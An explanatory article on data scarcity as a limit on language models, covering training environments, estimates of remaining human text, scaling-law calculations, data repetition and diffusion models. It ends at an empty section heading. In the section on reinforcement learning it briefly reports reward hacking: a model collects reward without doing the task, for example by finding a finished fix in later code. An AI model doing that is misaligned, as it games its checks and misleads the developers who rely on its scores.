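# Data scarcity as a limit on language models, and the proposal to generate training environments without end

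## Why would a language model stop improving without new data?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Language models run chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, and newer agents that write software or operate a web browser. For years developers have improved them by training larger models on more text, nearly all of it written by people. Some researchers expect improvement to stall when that text runs out because, they argue, a model cannot learn more than its training material contains. Others argue that models can create new training material themselves, by writing tasks that include a way to check the answer, and that this supply has no fixed limit.

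The dispute uses a few technical terms, and one programming exercise can illustrate most of them. The exercise asks for a function that takes a list of meetings, each with start and end times, and merges any that overlap. Given 9 to 11 and 10 to 12, the function should return 9 to 12. Whoever set the exercise also wrote eight tests, each an input with its correct output, and keeps them hidden. Some tests cover edge cases, such as an empty list or two meetings where one ends at 10 and the other starts at 10.

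### How a model learns from text and from attempts

A language model handles text as tokens, units that average a little less than a word. Its parameters, usually many billions of numbers, determine how it predicts the next token from the previous ones, and training adjusts them.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty about the right token gives zero. Suppose the text includes a forum page on which someone solved the meetings exercise, and the words "sort the list by" are followed by "start". The loss there is high if the model gave most of its probability to "length"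 and low if it gave most to "start", and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

Post-training is what developers do afterwards to turn a text predictor into something useful. Part of it is further imitation, of worked solutions from experts or other models. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in which the model acts, receives a score called the reward, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts of this process. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, here a computer on which it can write and run code. A task is one goal within that setting, together with a way to check whether the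 model reached it. The verifier, which Barber and Denain call the "grader", performs that check. For the meetings exercise, it runs the eight hidden tests. The industry uses these terms loosely. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

If the model tries the exercise 64 times and nine attempts pass every test, training makes what happened in those nine more likely and what happened in the other 55 less likely. Nobody has to supply a solution. The common algorithms learn by comparing attempts, so the model learns nothing if all 64 pass or all 64 fail, and a task becomes less useful as the model masters it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggestion was to drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent.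 A model may also find a way to collect the reward without doing the work, for instance by looking up the finished fix in a later version of the same code. The interviewees named this problem, known as reward hacking, as a top concern.

Synthetic data is training data generated by an automated process, often a language model. A developer could ask a model for a thousand variants of the meetings exercise with solutions, run every solution against tests, and train the next model on the variants whose solutions pass. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a piece of journalism from Transformer that gives both sides of the dispute, describes the same procedure for mathematics problems. The procedure works for mathematics because checking an answer is easier than finding one.

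### Three kinds of shortage

Some of the disagreement arises because "running out of data" is ambiguous. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes between data quantity, quality and coverage in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits this breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

Quantity means more exercises at a similar level. For example, a developer might have ten thousand exercises at about the level of the one about meetings and want a million.

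Higher-quality data demonstrates the same skills better. For example, many people have posted functions that merge meetings. Many of those functions presumably fail when one meeting ends just as the next begins, and few of the posts explain why sorting the list first makes the problem easy. A model would learn more from an expert's step-by-step solution or a harder version of the exercise. Forethought also counts filtering as improving quality, since deleting the bad posts raises the average.

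A shortage of coverage is a lack of any data on some skill. The web has many finished programs but far fewer records of how programmers debugged them, such as how one found out why the calendar failed only for users in one time zone. Forethought gives the example of financial spreadsheets, where a dataset may include many completed models but no record of how an analyst built one. A thousand new variants of the meetings exercise would ease a shortage of quantity but not a shortage of coverage.

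### The argument in four steps

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, is the clearest published statement that data is the limit and that models need a self-renewing source of it. It only briefly explains why a fixed source runs out. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) had already argued that point at length, and *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) condensed most of the reasoning into one paragraph. The argument below combines the three papers.

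1. Past gains needed larger datasets as well as more computation. Developers raised the number of parameters and the number of training tokens together, and researchers fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the loss from both. Jiang and colleagues took these laws as a sign that still more data would bring further gains, and they expected informative data to become a limiting factor as hardware and training methods improved. Forethought disputes that the pattern must continue, because progress in training methods consists of reaching the same ability with less computation and less data.

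2. Human text is finite. Silver and Sutton are concerned with the useful part of it, the sources that could still improve a strong model, and they think developers have used up most of these or soon will. They see the limit approaching in mathematics, coding and science. Some knowledge was never in the stock to begin with: no dataset contains the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Researchers disagree about when the text will run out and about what else to count, since people could record far more than they now publish (Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their work for four months, which comes to some 300 years of experience).

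3. A learner cannot take in more than its dataset or environment holds. Once the model passes all eight tests on every attempt, another million attempts teach it nothing. Random changes to the number and length of the meetings would help for a while, but every variant still asks for merging, and no quantity of them will teach the model to design a database. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about any simulator with adjustable settings, whose range of tasks may be vast but was settled when someone designed it. The quarrel is over what "holds" means, because AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that were new to human players in games whose rules fit on a page.

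4. Continued progress therefore needs a source of ever new data, and language models might supply it by writing environments. Silver and Sutton say the source has to improve along with the learner, which would soon outstrip any fixed procedure for generating data. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and went on to generate a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. What they mostly have in mind for the future is experience of the world itself, with rewards from signals like exam results or a user's resting heart rate. The proposal that models should write the environments is a separate one. Jiang and colleagues sketched it, and *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) took it up with environments in the form of program code. A model that had mastered the meetings exercise might write a simulated office building, a task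 of booking rooms for the merged meetings at the lowest cost, and tests to check the bookings; then it would train on that and write something harder. Sceptics doubt both the supply and its effect: Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that self-written environments will hardly show in overall progress.

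### Collecting data as the central problem

*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, raised the worry with a thought experiment in which the field of deep learning gets algorithms from ten years ahead and 10,000 times its present computation. If no one would know what to apply them to, the field lacks something to train on.

Jiang and colleagues built a research programme around that kind of doubt. They argued that the field had focused on how to learn from given data and neglected where the data should come from. They called the neglected problem exploration, which in reinforcement learning means trying unfamiliar actions to see what they yield. They extended the term to cover the search for useful training data of every kind, including whole new environments.

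They argue that ordinary exploration does not go far enough, because a simulator in reinforcement learning, like a dataset in pretraining, fixes in advance the range of experiences available for training. Clever exploration changes which of those experiences an agent has and how often, but it cannot add any from outside that range. Their running example is an assistant that shops and makes bookings on the web. If it trains on a frozen copy of the web, it will fail on page designs that the copy lacks, and it will fall behind the news and the shops' stock.

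The obvious remedy is to keep collecting data while people use the assistant, and this has a trap of its own. Say the assistant happens to find good deals on Amazon. It goes there more often, so more of its new data comes from Amazon, so it gets better at Amazon, until it never visits the other shops, some of which may be cheaper. The authors call this the bootstrap problem and borrow a formula for the point at which learning sticks. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that a model with those parameters brings in, and L for the loss on a piece of data Z. The system is stuck at θ* when

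$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta^*)}\,[L(Z,\theta)]$$

that is, when the parameters that best fit the incoming data are the same ones that brought it in. Retraining then returns the model unchanged. Data keeps arriving the whole time.

To keep improving, a model needs some process that searches for data it can still learn from. Jiang and colleagues require that a new environment leave the model room to improve, let it improve efficiently, and have a solution consistent with what other environments teach. The original meetings exercise fails the first condition once the model has mastered it. Proving a famous open conjecture leaves plenty of room to improve, but a model that makes no progress on the proof learns nothing from it. An exercise that keeps back-to-back meetings separate, when all the others merge them and the instructions don't mention the difference,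 would conflict with what the others teach.

As a possible engine for the search they suggest a large generative model whose outputs are programs, each program being an environment. They expect it to go wrong if left alone. Most of the programs would be malformed, most of the valid ones would have nothing to do with any problem that people care about, and the search could fasten on a small corner of what is possible. So they score each candidate environment m on more than its teaching value:

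$$\text{score}(m) = C(m,\pi) + \alpha_D \sum_i \Delta_D(m, m_i) - \sum_k \alpha_k\, \Delta_G(m, \bar{m}_k)$$

C(m, π) is how much the current model π stands to learn from environment m. The sum with the plus sign rewards distance from the best environments found so far (m<sub>i</sub>), which keeps the search varied. The sum with the minus sign penalises distance from a set of seed environments (m̄<sub>k</sub>), which reflect tasks of real interest. The α's are weights. People can steer the search by changing the seeds and the weights as it proceeds.

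The paper argues that a system will keep becoming more general if and only if something keeps exploring for it beyond any fixed dataset or simulator. One model counts as more general than another if it reaches a passing standard on more tasks and does at least as well on every task that the other passes. The paper acknowledges that it has no specific method for the search that its score describes.

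## How much human-written text is left to train on?

How urgently developers need a new source of data depends on how much human-written text remains. Most discussion of that question goes back to one estimate from Epoch AI, first published as *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) and reworked with a different method under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 version puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032 for when a single training run will use the whole stock. Both results come from multiplying rough estimates, some of which matter a good deal for how to interpret the results.

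### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index, the set of pages that its search engine can return. They measured how often various words occur in a large, clean sample of web pages. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. An estimate from any single word is noisy, so they used 100 words, from very common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds 75 billion distinct addresses.

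The method has several weaknesses. The counts came from Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results for the same words as the ordinary search page. English makes up around 45 percent of Common Crawl, and if its share of the whole web is nearer 20 percent, the index could be 2.25 times as large as estimated. The index also showed no steady growth over the previous decade, although the number of internet users kept rising. Dead links may cancel out new pages, Google may hold its index to a fixed size, or the method may miss growth outside the West, but the paper does not establish which explanation is right.

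Multiplying the number of pages by the amount of text on each page gives a raw stock of hundreds of trillions of tokens, with an upper estimate of about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion).

### From raw text to usable text

A lot of the web is spam, duplicated text or lists of links, so filtering for quality lowers the count. Repetition raises it again, because a model can train on good text several times before the benefit fades. The 300 trillion is therefore an "effective" figure, so a page that a model can usefully train on four times counts as four pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition multiplies the count by two to five, which implies between 60 and 150 trillion distinct tokens of good text. Comparing a real dataset with the full 300 trillion would therefore overstate how much unused text is left.

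Filtering and repetition also explain most of the gap between the two versions of the estimate. The 2022 version assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated material like books, news and scientific papers. It estimated the supply at about 9 trillion words, or a little over 10 trillion tokens, and predicted that developers would use it up by about 2024. Later experiments by other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can do better than curated collections. This finding raised the estimated supply fivefold, and allowing for repetition multiplied it by another two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion.

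Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, so a single model had passed the 2022 forecast's central estimate of the high-quality stock in the predicted year. Datasets kept growing, and a year later the Chinese company Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its model Qwen3. The forecast was roughly right about the timing of demand, but its estimate of the supply was too low. That error is a reason for caution about the newer estimate too, since the estimate of usable text grew about thirtyfold in two years and hardly any of the increase was new writing.

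The 2022 paper also estimated the supply of text of any quality at 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, enough to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. It treated the upper end of that range as the least reliable. Reaching even 10 quadrillion words would take a worldwide effort to record text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

### When demand meets supply

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues made two projections and gave them equal weight. One simply extends the historical growth of training datasets. The other starts from computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs

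$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations in total. According to the scaling law behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a fixed budget C produces the best model when D is about 20 times N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

The amount of text required grows with the square root of computation, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires only ten times as much text. At 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the formula gives a dataset of about 400 trillion tokens, which is as large as the projected stock of text. The median projected date for reaching this point is 2028.

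More recent figures for computation fit that date well. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and says that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. By the formula, such a run would use 41 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, training runs would reach a hundred times Grok 4's computation in just under three years, so the crossing again falls in 2028. However, the calculation counts all the computation as pretraining on text, and developers now use a growing share of it for reinforcement learning, which needs much less human writing.

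Developers also have a commercial reason to depart from the 20-to-1 ratio, and this brings the date forward. A smaller model trained on more text costs more text up front but less computation every time somebody uses it. Training beyond the optimal ratio in this way goes by the name of overtraining. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters saw 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the optimum. If a developer overtrains by a factor k, the formula becomes

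$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20k}{6}\,C}$$

so the need for text grows with the square root of k. Overtraining by 5 takes about 2.2 times as much text for the same computation, and overtraining by 100 takes ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues find that the crossing moves to 2027 in the milder case and to 2025 in the extreme one. To see which was plausible, they built a simple model of a developer's profits. The best policy ranged from almost no overtraining to a factor of about 100, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price.

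The extreme case has not publicly come true, as no developer has announced a dataset anywhere near 300 trillion tokens in 2025 or since. A likely reason, given in the 2024 paper, is that developers overtrain their small models much more than their largest ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of close to 100.

### What developers disclose

Epoch AI's table of training-set sizes runs to August 2025. Two technical reports from the summer of 2026, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* and *Motif 3*, give newer figures.

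| Model | Published | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including non-text data |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | about 12 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | about 12.5 trillion |

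These totals are not strictly comparable. Epoch's table seems to mix words with tokens. It lists 9 trillion for Databricks' DBRX, which reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the tokenizers other models use. About 70 percent of its total comes from the Nemotron datasets, which are available to anyone. Solar Open 2's 12 trillion tokens include a trillion from a stricter selection of text it had already trained on. It also started from an earlier model's parameters, so it benefits from text not counted in its total.

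OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no dataset sizes for their flagship models. Epoch's table has no row for any Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI never reported the number in the GPT-4 row. The largest entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, appears to have been calculated backward from computing power, since the table lists 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model of the same date. The best public figure is therefore Alibaba's 36 trillion, about an eighth of the effective stock. If most of those tokens were distinct, they would make up a quarter to slightly more than half of the distinct text behind that stock. The two reports from 2026 are weak evidence about the frontier, because neither comes from a leading developer.

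### Working out a date

Anyone can redo the forecast with a disclosed dataset and a growth rate. If a dataset of size D₀ grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock S after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g}$$

years. Take Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in late April 2025 and the growth rate of 2.7 a year in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025. Then t = ln(8.33)/ln(2.7) = 2.13 years, and the largest dataset reaches 300 trillion tokens in June 2027.

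Epoch's table of datasets gives a faster growth rate, 3.7 times a year. The answer also depends on the stock of text, which could be three times smaller or larger within the estimate's uncertainty interval.

| Stock | At 2.7 times a year | At 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | May 2026 | February 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | September 2028 | November 2027 |

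A tenfold change in the estimated stock moves the date by little more than two years, because demand grows exponentially. The assumed growth rate is less reliable than the stock estimate. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, the largest in August 2026 would hold about 130 trillion tokens. There is no public evidence of one that size, though a leading developer could have one without disclosing it. Epoch AI also expects the growth of human-written datasets to slow as developers move computation into reasoning training, so the dates in the table are probably too early.

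*AI in 2030* is the closest thing to an official update of the forecast, though it doesn't include a new count of the text on the web. It still estimates the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and says that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027 but that data overall is unlikely to run out by 2030.

### What could shrink the stock

The arithmetic above shows how much threats to the supply matter. At 2.7-fold growth a year, losing half of the stock brings the crossing forward by ln(2)/ln(2.7) years, or about eight months, and losing three quarters brings it forward by about 17 months.

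Website owners can try to withhold text from developers with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors may read. The file can allow Google's search crawler but refuse the crawlers that collect training data. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens starts from what Google indexes, so it includes pages whose owners don't allow them to be used for training. Robots.txt is only a request, so how much text a refusal removes depends on the law and on whether the developer respects it. Refusals probably reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity, since news publishers and large forums have the most to gain from charging for access.

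Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had negotiated content licences worth millions with platforms and publishers. A licence restores access only for the developer that pays, so the amount of text available for training now varies between developers.

The amount of machine-written text is harder to estimate. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi, 2025) cites two estimates. A study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found AI-generated material in 74.2 percent of newly published web pages, and a separate analysis attributed 30 to 40 percent of the active web to machines. The Ahrefs figure counts any page with some AI text, including pages that people mostly wrote themselves. Even if developers had to discard 40 percent of the stock, the crossing would come only six months sooner. Developers with web archives from before 2022 also still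 have a mostly clean copy of older human text. The lasting problems are telling human and machine text apart and a slower inflow of new human writing.

### What could enlarge it

The biggest reserve of human text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. To extend this to all closed platforms, they divided each site's total by its share of web traffic. The answers ranged from 580 trillion tokens for Instagram to 3,000 trillion for Facebook, and Reddit, a public site they included as a check, gave 140 trillion. The average they settled on, 760 trillion, is obviously rough. Messaging adds about as much again. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the paper converts to 165 trillion tokens a year. (The conversion seems to run the wrong way. An average message had 5.66 words,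 which should make about seven tokens, where the paper has 4.5.)

Including platforms and messages could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but the paper finds that this would delay the crossing by only a year and a half. Developers probably couldn't use much of this text, according to the paper, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the writing is often poor, and the text is divided among competing companies.

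A hundred million scanned books would hold only about 14 trillion tokens, slightly less than Llama 3's training set. This assumes an average of 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens, per book, as in one sample that Villalobos and colleagues measured. Their main appeal is their quality. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

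Video offers more data, though transcripts are only a small part of it. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and speech can't exceed four or five tokens a second, so ten years of uploads would give at most 50 trillion tokens of transcript even if somebody talked the whole time. To count the images as well, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many text tokens an image is equivalent to. One source's estimate was about three, and image-processing models often use hundreds, so they took the geometric mean, about 30. At that rate, all online video is about a quadrillion tokens and photographs are a few hundred trillion, which they considered too little to change their conclusions.

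A year later Epoch AI was more optimistic. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. It counts tokens as existing models do, at several hundred per image rather than 30, which presumably explains much of the change. Ten times as much data would allow another 2.3 years of growth at 2.7 times a year. The extra tokens only help if training on them improves valuable abilities about as much as training on text does. As of 2025, models still failed visual questions that were simpler than the written ones they could answer.

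## How far can more computation replace missing data?

Training computation grows about fivefold a year while the stock of human text hardly grows, so a developer who runs short of text will want to spend more computation on the text it has. It can build a larger model, train on the same text several times, or change the training method. The scaling law behind the Chinchilla model gives an estimate of how much a larger model alone could help.

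### The scaling law and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted one formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure whether "We met on" continues with "Monday" or "Tuesday"). A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from using a finite model. B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from finite training, since the model has seen only a sample of all possible text and has taken a limited number of training steps on it.

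*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a check by Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants were slightly off because DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. The 2022 constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants are consistent with the 20 that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The refit puts E at about 1.817, A at 482 and B at 2,085, with exponents of 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β.

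Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. If those tokens were all the text in the world, a model ten times larger would reach 1.929, and one a hundred times larger 1.909. No model could get below 1.892, however large, because the data term would stay at 0.075.

### What an infinitely large model would save

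The same formula gives the amount of data a larger model saves. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel claims that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss by only a factor of about ten. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short.

Start from a model that makes the best use of its computation. Since computation is about 6ND, a 1 percent larger model must make do with 1 percent less data. At the optimum this exchange neither helps nor hurts, which means that

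$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D<sup>β</sup>. An infinitely large model has no parameter term. If it trains on D′ tokens, it reaches the same loss when

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

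The saving in data depends only on the exponents α and β, not on A, B, E or the size of the budget. The 2022 exponents (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) give a factor of 8.5 and the refit gives 7.1, so Patel's "about ten" is slightly high. Changing either refitted exponent by its standard error gives a factor between 6.6 and 7.8. The saving is small because the parameter term is only about half of the avoidable loss. Removing that term lets the data term double without raising the total loss, and it doubles when the dataset shrinks about sevenfold.

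A finite increase in model size saves less data. By the refit, a model 20 times larger than the optimum needs about a quarter of the data. The saving is larger for an overtrained model like Llama 3 70B, a factor of about 33 by the formula, because most of its avoidable loss is in the parameter term. Most present models are overtrained to some degree, so the factor of ten probably understates the saving for them.

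These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models behind the fit, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and saw 5 to 500 billion tokens. An infinitely large model has zero tokens per parameter, and the formula already fits poorly when that ratio is low. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar computation, and they couldn't explain why. If those runs are typical of huge models on small datasets, the true saving is below seven.

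*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, found a more systematic error. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent, and its predictions are off by several percent where N and D are most out of balance. That is a large error, since the two penalties together make up only 8 percent of Chinchilla's loss. The paper's alternative formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k before adding E. In the main fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The optimum satisfies the same condition as before, so the formula for the saving still applies, with new exponents.

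| Fit | α | β | Most that model size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The last row shows how much the answer depends on the data and the training recipe. None of the fits suggests that increasing model size alone could reduce the data needed by a factor of a hundred. But they all assume that the model is trained on each token only once and that the recipe stays the same when data becomes scarce.

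### Reading the same text again

The data term reflects both a shortage of text and a shortage of training steps, and repeated passes over the same text add steps but no new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study of this repetition, with over 400 training runs of models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

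They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective quantity of data. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where their runs put R* at about 15. Four passes then count as 3.7 datasets' worth of fresh text and 16 passes as 10.5. However many passes follow, the total never exceeds 16. (The "effective" stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for a modest amount of repetition, so this isn't a further sixteenfold reserve.)

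The formula implies that extra passes may become useless but never harmful. That turned out to be too kind, as Muennighoff and colleagues partly knew, since some of their own runs got worse with repetition. Training on the same text for too long leads a model to memorise it, and its loss on unseen text rises. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this on small models of 23 to 361 million parameters, comparing each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to half after four or five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, followed

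$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R_{\text{total}}-1)\,N}{U}$$

where R<sub>total</sub> counts all passes. For four passes with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the penalty is about 0.003. With one distinct token per parameter it is 0.066, some 25 times as much. So a larger model on a fixed text pays more for every repetition, and at some point extra computation does damage however the developer spends it. For half a billion distinct tokens, they predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes.

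The order of the passes also matters. Finishing all the repeats of one portion of the text before starting the next raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so the turning point they found may not hold for other recipes.

### Changing the recipe

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked what the best training recipe would be if computation were unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard recipe, too many passes over the data made the models worse, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

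The fix was mainly weight decay, an old technique that discourages memorising by pulling the parameters toward zero throughout training. The largest models did best with it set to 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. When weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were all tuned for each model size, larger models always had lower loss. The loss followed 0.05/N<sup>1.02</sup> + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 3.43 is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under the standard recipe.

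Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text with different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for infinitely many infinitely large models is 3.17. Since the data was identical in all three cases, the lowest loss in the scaling law depends on the training method as well as the data.

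The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, a figure that comes from a chain of extrapolated curves. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. For the best single model, the factor was 2.09. Using an ensemble takes more computation because every member has to run, but a single 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mix of real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

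They also report a factor of 17.5 for further training in mathematics. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 4 billion tokens, had a combined average score of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on 73 billion tokens by an earlier recipe scored 39.2. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The score on 4 billion tokens rose from 30.6 to 40.6, but 3.9 of those ten points came from using smaller batches, which the 73-billion-token run didn't use.

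In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in the same direction, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on only 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, then lowered it and saved a copy once the model settled. Each new copy also learned to match the previous copy's probabilities for every possible next token. The final prediction was a weighted average of the copies' predictions. After 960 passes over the data in total, the system performed as well as nanochat, a public recipe for small models, would with 12.9 times as much data. Ordinary ensembling with 256 passes already gave a factor of about ten, so the new parts of the method account for a small share of the total. The final system correctly answered 49 percent of the grade-school science questions in the ARC-Easy test.

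### Diffusion models

Some researchers propose changing what the model predicts. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead fills in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Each pass over a passage hides different tokens, so repeating the passage gives the model a new prediction task.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens. The autoregressive models were better at first but then began to overfit. On 100 million tokens, they did best at 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. Fitting the formula for effective data gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models, against 15 for autoregressive models.

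Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover at larger scale. A diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on half a billion distinct tokens as an autoregressive one did on 1.5 billion, so they estimate that diffusion models need a third as much data. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests. The saving in data requires more computation. Earlier comparisons found that a diffusion model may need up to 16 times as much to match an autoregressive model when no tokens are repeated.

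It isn't clear that diffusion itself causes the advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with similar random noise and weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to autoregressive models helped but didn't close the gap. The choice of autoregressive baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which Kim and colleagues found much too weak for large models on repeated text, so a fair comparison would need to use the best training settings for each kind.

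### The cost at full scale

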